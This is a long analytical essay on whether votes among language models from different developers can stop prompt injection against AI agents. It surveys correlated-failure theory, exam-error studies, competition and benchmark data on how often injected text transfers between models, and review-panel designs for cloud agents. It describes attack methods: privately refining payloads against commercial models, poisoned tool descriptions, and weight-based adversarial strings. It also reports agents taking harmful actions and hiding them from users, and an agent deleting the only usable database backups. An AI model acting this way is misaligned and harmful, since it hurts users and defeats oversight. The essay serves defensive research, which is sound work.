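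Suppose a developer picks two models from the population at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. For a given payload, the chance that both are fooled is θ(x)². The average over all payloads is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average over payloads and Var(θ) is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one payload to another. Independence would give only the first term. Since a variance can't be negative, the two models fail together at least as often as independence implies, and more often whenever some payloads are harder than others.

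In this argument, the models fail together because they face the same difficult inputs, even if they don't copy each other or share a developer. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same condition, each lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% that independence would give.

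The effect can be much larger. Suppose a tenth of payloads are strong, with θ = 0.82, and the rest are weak, with θ = 0.02. The average is still 10%, since 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1. But the variance is 0.0576, so a payload fools both of two models 6.8% of the time, compared with 1% if the models failed independently.

For a larger panel, the binomial formula above gives the chance of failure on each kind of payload, with θ in place of p. A 2 of 3 vote fails on a strong payload with probability 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 + 0.82³, or about 91.4%, and on a weak one with probability about 0.12%. The average is 0.1 × 91.4% + 0.9 × 0.12%, or about 9.3%.

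| Rule | Independent failures | Mixed payloads, chosen at random | Strong payloads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 9.3% | 91% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 9.6% | 96% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 55% |

A 2 of 3 vote therefore adds almost no protection here, even though every model on the panel resists 90% of attacks. Against strong payloads, it does worse than a single model. Eckhardt and Lee proved that this happens whenever θ is above one half, because most of the voters are likely to be wrong. As a majority panel grows, it fails on nearly every strong payload and almost no weak ones, so in this example its overall failure rate approaches 10%, the same as for one model.

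Requiring unanimity works better, because the chance that every model is fooled always falls as the panel grows. With three models, however, that chance is still 55 times higher than it would be if the models were fooled independently. Unanimity also lets a single deviating model block every action.

These numbers are invented, as were Eckhardt and Lee's, because nobody had measured θ for real software. In one of their examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs lowers the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if the programs failed independently, it would lower the rate more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence. They also showed that if no input makes more than half the population of programs fail, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable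 as a single program.

A developer might hope to beat these averages by choosing models that have different weaknesses. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* credits Littlewood and Miller with the argument that different methods of development may make a set of programs more dependable. In the notation above, if models from two developers have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, their chance of failing together is

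E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is negative if payloads that are harder for one developer's models to resist tend to be easier for the other's. The pair would then fail together less often than independent models. In the extreme case, no payload would fool both. This is the best theoretical argument for buying models from several companies, but whether the covariance is negative in practice has to be measured.

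### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers were relying on separately written programs before anyone had properly tested whether the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions two examples. The slat and flap control system of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red if they disagreed. Both systems required the programs to agree and had a safe fallback if they didn't.

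To test independence, Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove shared faults.

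The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 output values was wrong.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the calculation. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, too large for random variation to explain. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

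In the preliminary analysis, every common fault turned up in programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university can't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for these mistakes. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the programmers tended to make mistakes in the same parts.

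#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph objected that the experiment used student programmers and a small problem, with too little testing and no disciplined development process. Avizienis and Lyu pointed to a UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

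Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a voter compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input. In their own programs, faults in apparently unrelated pieces of code had often caused failures on the same input. Counting identical faults therefore could not show that the UCLA programs failed independently, and Knight and Leveson found no published test of whether they did. They also noted that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ.

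This is one side's account of the dispute, but a later project led by NASA supports it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the project, which used 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently, and its team included Kelly, one of their critics. The critics may still have been right that a better process would produce fewer common failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that had tested this.

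Both sides could agree that voting helped. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. If failures were independent, the formula would give only one or two. The review *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, likewise finds clear evidence of some gain over a single program but no agreement on its size.

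#### The experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI systems as the programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus combined 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them, which is sometimes different.

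Voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Most of this gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. Voting did little about a mistake that several programs shared. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs each on average, with a maximum of 419.

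Using different coding tools did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and had both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

None of these experiments included an attacker. A group of three that fails on 419 inputs in a million is very reliable if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who knew one of those 419 and could submit it at will would defeat the group every time.

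### An attacker who chooses the input

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution that reflects normal use. This may be roughly true of radar echoes, but it isn't true of malicious emails, because the attacker writes them and can look for the wording that fools the most models.

They proved that randomly chosen programs fail independently only if θ is the same for every input, except possibly those with zero probability in normal use. An engineer assessing ordinary reliability can ignore those exceptions, but an attacker may deliberately write one. A payload could therefore fool every model even if the models fail independently in normal use.

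The same problem arises if such payloads are merely rare. Suppose one payload in 100,000 fools every model, and every other payload has an independent 10% chance of fooling each model. A 2 of 3 vote then fails on 2.8% of random payloads, almost exactly the rate expected if the models failed independently on all payloads. A benchmark of 1,000 random payloads would have a 99% chance of including none that fool every model. An attacker who finds one succeeds every time, even against a larger panel or a unanimous vote.

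An attacker can find a strong payload without using the gateway. If the panel consists of commercial models, the attacker can open accounts with the same providers and test thousands of emails privately before sending one, refining them as the adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* do. Keeping the choice of models secret would make the search harder, but it doesn't protect against a payload that works on most of the available models. If a developer secretly draws three models from the population in the worked example, a strong payload still beats a 2 of 3 vote 91% of the time.

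Averages can still be useful in security. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probability models of redundancy remain valid in this setting. Many attackers do not search for a payload that works against a particular set of models. Someone who sends the same email to thousands of companies may not know which models read it, and an average over the payloads in circulation is a fair guide to how often that person will succeed. But the average holds only while attackers keep sending the same mixture of payloads.

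Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. They were writing about life-critical software, where nobody was choosing inputs to cause a failure. An attacker who chooses inputs this way makes it even harder to show by testing that language models fail independently.

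Because the attacker chooses the payload, a low average rate of joint failure does not limit what they can achieve, even if that rate is exactly what independent failures would produce. The only firm guarantee is the counting rule. If the most effective payload the attacker can find fools fewer than q models, the gateway will not run the attacker's call, however strongly the models' failures are correlated on other inputs.

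## How often different models fail on the same input

No one can work out from theory how often one injected text will fool enough models to win a vote, but researchers have gathered two kinds of evidence. Some studies compare the mistakes that models make on exam questions, where nobody is trying to mislead them. Others test whether a text that hijacked one model also hijacks others. Mistakes on exams are weak evidence of how models fail under attack, so the two sets of results need separate treatment.

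### Mistakes on ordinary questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

If two models each picked a wrong option at random, they would choose the same one 12.7% of the time on HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, and 33.3% of the time on Helm, where every question has four. When both models were wrong, they actually chose the same option 42.3% of the time on average on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

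A regression then estimated how much shared traits raise a pair's agreement rate. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where the architecture of many models is secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. These effects are small next to the overall agreement rate. By the regression's estimate, two HuggingFace models of average accuracy that share neither a developer nor an architecture still give the same wrong answer about 40% of the time.

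When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their estimated agreement was about 13.5 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on HuggingFace. This makes panels harder to design, because the accurate models worth including also tend to agree more.

Good models may share errors because they get the easy questions right and mostly miss the ones that contain a trap. Some of the shared "errors" may also be correct answers that the exam marks wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and found that all 666 pairs shared wrong answers more often than chance would produce. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of those, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley regards such questions as exceptional,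 but they would make up a larger share of the errors of accurate models, which make few others.

Agreement on wrong answers above the rate expected from random guessing also doesn't prove that two models share training data or anything else, because a wrong option that resembles the right one will attract people as well as models. It does show that wrong votes won't spread evenly across the options, and voting relies on that spread to keep a wrong answer from winning.

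Asking one model repeatedly would not replace asking several different models, because one model can keep making the same mistake. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

#### A vote on Colombian law

Exam data can also show how well a vote would have done. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843 out of 1, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.905.

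Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models, which averaged 0.746 on their own. Voting beat 11 of them, so the paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote lost to the four best models, whose votes were combined with those of models as weak as Command R, which scored 0.577.

Correlated errors seem to be a bigger problem than weak members, though. If 15 models with that average accuracy had made independent errors, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The vote's score is hard to explain unless the errors were strongly correlated. Manrique and colleagues report that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They give no chance baseline for this figure, and the baseline would not be low with only three wrong options.

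At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. Fifteen random guesses would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

Some of the hardest questions were hard because the models lacked information they needed. A few asked about a legal document that nobody had given the models, and one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data. The models failed together on these questions regardless of how differently their developers had trained them.

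#### What exam errors can tell a gateway designer

The 42% and 60% figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two models that each get 20% of questions wrong could both be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the questions.

A payment has millions of possible wrong account numbers, whereas an exam question has only a handful of possible wrong answers. Models that misread an invoice in different ways would therefore rarely produce the same number, so a vote should catch these errors well. An injected email that states the account number removes this protection, because the models it fools then agree close to 100% of the time.

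The exam results are most relevant to emails that deceive without giving instructions, such as a false notice that a supplier has changed banks, because spotting the deception takes judgement, much as a trick question does. The closest data to this case come from a third test by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the regression estimated a correlation of about 0.65 between their deviations from the human ratings. Some of this correlation must come from the human raters' own errors, because a mistaken human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Still, models from different developers evidently make similar judgements about documents.

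Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers, which resembles panel review. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Some graders were especially lenient toward models from their own developer, so a proposer and its reviewers should at least come from different companies.

### Attacks written by people

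The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on one model that also succeed on another. The largest collections of attacks for measuring it come from two public competitions.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. When the organisers replayed attacks on other models, those that had worked on a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. The organisers warned of "correlated failures across different AI systems".

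One template from that contest worked against models from three developers. With small changes to suit the task, it caused violations in 58% of the tested behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. However, the contest mixed indirect injections with attacks typed by the user, so its averages don't measure indirect injection alone, which is the threat that voting addresses.

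The second competition tested only indirect injection, and none of the 13 models proved immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Over about three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts across 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and control of a computer screen, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

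These rates need some adjustment before they apply to a gateway. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final answer. Concealment doesn't matter for a gateway, because it has already run the call by then. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 16%. However, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which call they needed to trigger. Most real attackers know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for a single turn.

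#### Replaying the successful attacks

To measure transfer, the team reran 2,679 selected successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had originally worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, failed on 16% of all attacks in the collection but on at least 44% of those that had succeeded against Opus. The two models' failures were therefore not independent.

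Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. An attack that works on a weak panel member may therefore fail on a strong one, in which case a vote can block it.

Attacks that had succeeded against a model did not always succeed when replayed on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the replays succeeded. Some of the difference between two models' results on the same attack is therefore due to chance.

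Dziemian and colleagues also searched for attacks that worked widely with only minimal changes. The largest group consisted of 63 nearly identical texts. Each had succeeded on some model in some scenario, and together they had succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, though these totals do not show that any single text worked on all nine. One person's idea therefore needed very little rewriting to work on models from several companies.

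Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which the organisers say may inflate the apparent transfer. This is arguably realistic for a gateway, because an attacker would do the same. But nobody in either competition was trying to beat several models with one text, and someone rewarded for doing so might have found texts that transferred better than any of these.

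### One set of attacks on six web agents

Competition data have uneven coverage because each text was written with a particular model in mind. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by running the same 630 test cases on six models. Each case combined one of 18 everyday tasks on a copy of a popular website with one of 35 injected texts. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link.

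GPT-5 clicked in 13% of cases, Llama 4 Maverick in 17%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 20%, GPT-OSS-120B in 27%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 30% and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%. Llama's low figure is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because it completed only 22% of the tasks when there was no attack.

Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 transferred to the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, with a high of 90% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. For attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39.1%. Korgul and colleagues say an attacker could develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

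In a test with shared cases, GPT-5 failed on 80 cases and DeepSeek-R1 on 273, and both failed on 71. Those 71 are 88.8% of GPT-5's failures and 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's. The percentages differ mostly because DeepSeek-R1 failed more often overall, rather than because attacks transfer more easily in one direction.

A voting gateway depends on the overlap, so it is more useful to convert the published percentages into counts and set them beside what independent failures would give:

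| Pair of models | Cases that fooled both, out of 630 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 72 | 16 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B | 65 | 22 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 24 |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 | 146 | 83 |

Although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 come from rival companies, they failed on the same attacks more than four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. If a gateway had required both to agree, Claude would have blocked only 8 of the 80 attacks that fooled GPT-5, and GPT-5 would have blocked 56 of the 128 that fooled Claude.

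Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this pattern when some inputs are much harder to resist than others, as they are in TRAP. Cases with buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 113 of Claude's 128. If half the cases used buttons, as the alternating design implies, accounting for this difference raises the expected overlap between GPT-5's and Claude's failures from 16 cases to about 28. The other 44 shared failures must come from something else in the text or the task, or from similarities between the models.

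The test has limits. The researchers ran the full set only once, although three runs on a sample of 120 cases gave success rates within 3 percentage points of each other. The texts were fixed templates, and lightly rewording them to suit the task sharply raised success on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. All six models date from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 is several generations old.

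### Attacks written by machines

Attacks found by automated search transfer between models much less often. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied poisoned tool descriptions in coding agents. A language model drafted a description, tested it on a simulated agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, and revised it over up to 20 rounds. Across copies of five commercial coding agents, the finished descriptions made Claude run a harmful command 87% of the time.

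The team then replaced Claude with other models and left the descriptions unchanged. The average success rate fell to 26%, with 40% on GPT-5, 21% on Grok-4 and 16% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages count every test case, including those where the attack had failed on Claude, so they are not transfer rates in the usual sense.

Results also varied widely around the average. With GPT-5 as the model, the attack succeeded 95% of the time in the copy of the Cline agent and never in the copy of Copilot, where it had worked 85% of the time with Claude. Xie and colleagues think this is because Copilot's prompt puts all the tool descriptions on one line, so the attack depended on how Claude interpreted the run-together text. Whatever the cause, the agent's prompt affected transfer as much as the choice of model did. A measurement taken with one company's agent may not hold for a gateway that words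 its instructions differently.

The lowest rates come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which used tasks from AgentDojo. One of its methods, GCG, needs access to a model's weights and searches for strings of word fragments that push the model towards the attacker's goal. These strings mostly look like gibberish. The researchers built them on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept cases in which the strings had worked at least once, and tried them on seven other models.

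The attack strings succeeded against larger Qwen models 22% to 36% of the time, and against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than 2% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, strings built for a single task succeeded 1.9% of the time, and strings built to work across many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time.

GPT-5 was still vulnerable to automated attack. The paper's other method, TAP, uses one language model to write injections in ordinary prose and improve them based on the target's responses. It needs no access to the weights, so the researchers could run it directly against GPT-5, and about 5% of runs succeeded. With four separate attempts at each pair of user task and attacker goal, the version of TAP designed to find widely reusable texts succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs. The failure to transfer was therefore shown only for gibberish strings from one small model. The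 paper did not test whether the prose attacks transfer between models, though these would be more worrying for a panel.

### Why the transfer rates differ

| Study | Origin of the attack text | First succeeded on | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | People competing for prizes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | People competing for prizes | Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5 |
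| Korgul and colleagues | Fixed templates in plain English | GPT-5 | 74% to 90% |
| Xie and colleagues | A language model revising tool descriptions | Claude 4 Sonnet | 16% to 40%, by model |
| *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* | A search using the model's weights | Qwen3-4B | Under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The method of attack probably explains much of the spread. A persuasive sentence relies on the model following plausible instructions, which every assistant learns to do. A string of fragments tuned to one model's weights exploits accidents of that model's training that a model trained elsewhere won't have. The Qwen models share a developer and much of their training, which fits the higher rates among them.

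The source model also matters, since an attack that beats a weak model may be too crude to beat a well-defended one. The first and last rows of the table differ in both method and source model, since one combines human writers with a strong source and the other combines gradient search with a weak source. In the competition, the source had a large effect even though people wrote all the attacks. Attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least 44% of the time, compared with 1% for those that had beaten Qwen. None of these studies compared human writers with gradient search on the same source model, so how much the method contributes is still unknown.

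Selection also inflates some figures. Dziemian and colleagues replayed only attacks that had succeeded somewhere, out of hundreds of thousands of attempts. Their 44% to 81% range applies only to attacks that had already beaten Opus, which 0.5% of attempts did. A gateway that required Opus to agree to every call would still benefit from that model's resistance.

These results also call for caution because the experiments used models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generation or earlier. Newer models resist more attacks, but their remaining failures don't necessarily overlap less. If anything, the competition results suggest that the attacks that still succeed will be the ones that transfer between models.

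### From pairs of models to a quorum

Each figure in the table describes one model or a pair of models. Evaluating a gateway requires knowing how often q of its n models propose the same call in the same round, which cannot be calculated from a transfer rate.

Suppose each of three models is fooled by 20 out of 100 payloads, and every pair has 10 of those in common, so all the pairwise transfer rates are 50%. A 2 of 3 vote can still fail at different rates. If the same 10 payloads fool all three models, the vote fails on 10. If no payload fools all three and each pair shares a different 10, the vote fails on 30, which is more than the 20 that fool each model alone.

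In the TRAP results, the overlaps between pairs of models are large enough to show roughly how many cases would fool every member of a panel made up of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 80 cases that fooled GPT-5, 72 also fooled Claude and 63 also fooled Gemini, so at least 55 (72 + 63 − 80) and at most 63 fooled all three.

The three pairwise overlaps are 72, 63 and 92 cases, for a total of 227. Each case that fooled all three models is counted three times in that total, so subtracting the number of such cases twice gives the number that fooled at least two models, which is between 101 and 117.

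| Rule | Attacks that would have succeeded, out of 630 | Share | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 80 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 101 to 117 | 16.0% to 18.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 55 to 63 | 8.7% to 10.0% | 0.8% |

On these cases, a 2 of 3 vote would have been less safe than using GPT-5 alone, though safer than using either of the other two models. The Colombian law vote had the same problem, because two or more weaker members can outvote the best one. Requiring unanimity would have stopped at least 17 of the 80 attacks that fooled GPT-5, a modest gain compared with the 75 it would have stopped if the models had failed independently.

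Even these figures estimate how often the same text fooled several models, whereas a gateway counts how many models propose the same action in the same round. In TRAP, each agent worked alone for up to 35 steps and could fall for the attack at any of them. Three agents that clicked the same button at steps 4, 9 and 20 would all count as failures, but their proposals would not have matched in any one round. In a real gateway, the models share a history and stay on the same step. This might make their mistakes coincide, or the models that weren't fooled might outvote the first one that was and move the task past the injected text before a second model fell for it.

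The competition results have a similar gap. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's call against the one the attacker wanted, so two models that followed the same injected text probably made much the same call. But two payments to the attacker for different amounts could both pass that check and still not match each other at the gateway. Settling the question would require giving every model the same frozen history at each step and recording the full call each one proposed, which none of these studies did.

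### What makes two models independent

A common base model is the most reliable sign that two models will fail on the same inputs. In the Helm data, Llama 3.2 90B, which can read images, and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3.2 90B being built on a related text-only version. The gibberish attacks that worked across the Qwen family but mostly failed outside it are further evidence. Two products fine-tuned from the same base model should therefore count as one voter.

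One exception in Bradley's comparison was Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which made unusually different mistakes from every other model, including its own base model. He suggests it as the best partner for anyone who wants a relatively independent second answer. Fine-tuning can evidently change a model's errors a great deal, but a developer would have to test the model to find out whether it had.

Having the same developer is a weaker sign that two models will fail together. In the 2025 competition, models from the same company shared weaknesses, and Bradley's analysis grouped Anthropic's models together. But in the Colombian results, models clustered by ability, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. In TRAP, GPT-5's failures carried over to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 81% of the time, less often than to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 or to DeepSeek-R1. Using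 models from three companies is a sensible minimum, but it falls far short of guaranteeing independence.

Companies can also share more than they disclose. Two developers may train on much the same web pages, or one may train its model on another model's output, which is called distillation. In the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the exam questions wrong, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Agreement that high is hard to attribute to coincidence, and a customer who put both on a panel would in effect have given one model two votes. None of these studies could separate the effects of shared data and distillation, because developers of closed models rarely publish their training data.

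A buyer can at least run candidate models on the same ordinary questions and look for matching wrong answers. This takes little effort, and it would have revealed the overlap between the Google and Writer models. But it is a poor guide to attacks, because models can agree on exam questions and still differ in how readily they follow a planted instruction. To measure how often attacks succeed against several models at once, the buyer has to run the same injections on every candidate and count those that succeed against more than one.

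The most encouraging evidence for mixed panels comes from *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, which tested identical injections in a tool's output and in its description. In tool output, they succeeded 54.9% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 8.8% on Gemini-3-Flash. In tool descriptions, the rates were 6.8% and 74.6%. Across all 13 models, moving the injection from one place to the other reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs.

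Two models can't both be fooled more often than the more resistant one is fooled. A gateway that required GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to agree would therefore have let through at most 8.8% of the attacks in tool output and 6.8% of those in descriptions. Each model alone was fooled by more than half the attacks in one of these places, but they were weak in different places, as Littlewood and Miller hoped models developed by different methods would be.

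The benefit depends on the attacker using only one surface. Someone who controls a tool writes both its description and its output, so they could put an injection in each and might fool Gemini with the description and GPT-4.1 with the output. The experiment did not test this combination.

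## Experiments with model panels that vote

A brief search of research preprints found no experiment that tested replicated proposing with different base models against prompt injection, though it may have missed one. The closest published studies each leave out part of this design.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* uses models and attacks that would suit a voting experiment, but it tested each model alone. Researchers could use the study's logs to count how many models each injection fooled, but not to tell whether those models would have proposed matching calls in the same round.

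Other researchers have tested panels that review one agent's proposals, and groups of models that exchange messages until they agree. Neither arrangement uses replicated proposing, but the results bear on which models should vote and whether voters should see one another's reasoning.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

He and Yu built Semantic Quorum Assurance, a form of panel review for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. They illustrate the danger with an agent whose job is to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. The agent finds a backup volume that is 95% full and contains a folder called `/backups/active/`. It takes "active" to mean backups that are still being compiled and deletes the contents, which were the only copies that could be used to restore the database. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access controls allow it.

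#### From contract to execution

Under the new system, the agent must fill in an execution contract instead of running commands itself. The contract names the resources to change, the exact operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. In one sample contract, the agent asks to delete files more than 30 days old from a folder of historical backups. Afterwards, at least one backup volume must still exist and the database must be online. The agent attaches a signed record of its evidence.

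The control software then scores the contract's risk from 0 to 1. It starts with the largest of three numbers:

R_base = max(B × P, γI, λD).

Here B is the share of the infrastructure that the change affects, P is the level of privilege it needs, I is how irreversible it is and D is how sensitive the data are. The operator sets the weights γ and λ. The software raises the score when the evidence is thin or out of date:

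R = 1 − (1 − R_base)(1 − ηU),

where U measures the uncertainty and η is another weight. Suppose a deletion has R_base = 0.8 and stale evidence makes ηU = 0.25. The score becomes 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85.

The score determines the size of the panel, which had two, four or seven reviewers in the tests. Each reviewer is a model prompted to play a role, such as security auditor or database administrator. The software ranks the available reviewers by their authority in the relevant field and by how much variety they would add. It then works down the ranking, skipping any reviewer whose past mistakes correlate too strongly with those of a reviewer already on the panel. It also limits how many reviewers can share a model family or a role. The correlation limit gets stricter as the risk rises. If no permitted panel exists, the software rejects the contract or refers it to someone else.

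Each reviewer runs in a sealed container and votes to approve or reject. The votes do not count equally. Reviewer i has a weight wᵢ for expertise in the field and a confidence score cᵢ, and the contract passes only if

Σ wᵢcᵢ ≥ τ(R), summed over the reviewers who approve,

where the threshold τ rises with the risk. The software calculates cᵢ from the reviewer's past accuracy and the quality of the evidence, because a model's own claim to be confident is unreliable.

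A rejection leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose four reviewers each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2. If three approve with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 2.3, so the action is approved even if the fourth reviewer rejects it. He and Yu give certain roles a veto so that a majority can't overrule the one specialist that has spotted a problem. If the action is deleting a backup, the obvious role to hold the veto would be the backup and recovery reviewer. A veto counts only if that reviewer's confidence score is high enough.

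Only the execution gate can change the infrastructure, and it rechecks the vote before it runs anything. He and Yu argue that if the gate and its keys are secure, no change can happen without a valid vote. They don't claim that a valid vote is always right. Whether it is right depends on the reviewers' judgement and has to be measured.

#### The results on 500 scenarios

He and Yu wrote 500 synthetic scenarios about cloud servers, databases and access permissions, and labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. In one unsafe scenario, the agent proposes to delete files from the volume that holds the only usable copy of the main database. They based 96 of the unsafe scenarios on known types of real incident. They used 100 scenarios to set the reviewers' weights and kept the other 400 for testing, of which 250 were safe and 120 unsafe. They ran each of these 370 five times and left the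 ambiguous ones out of the main results.

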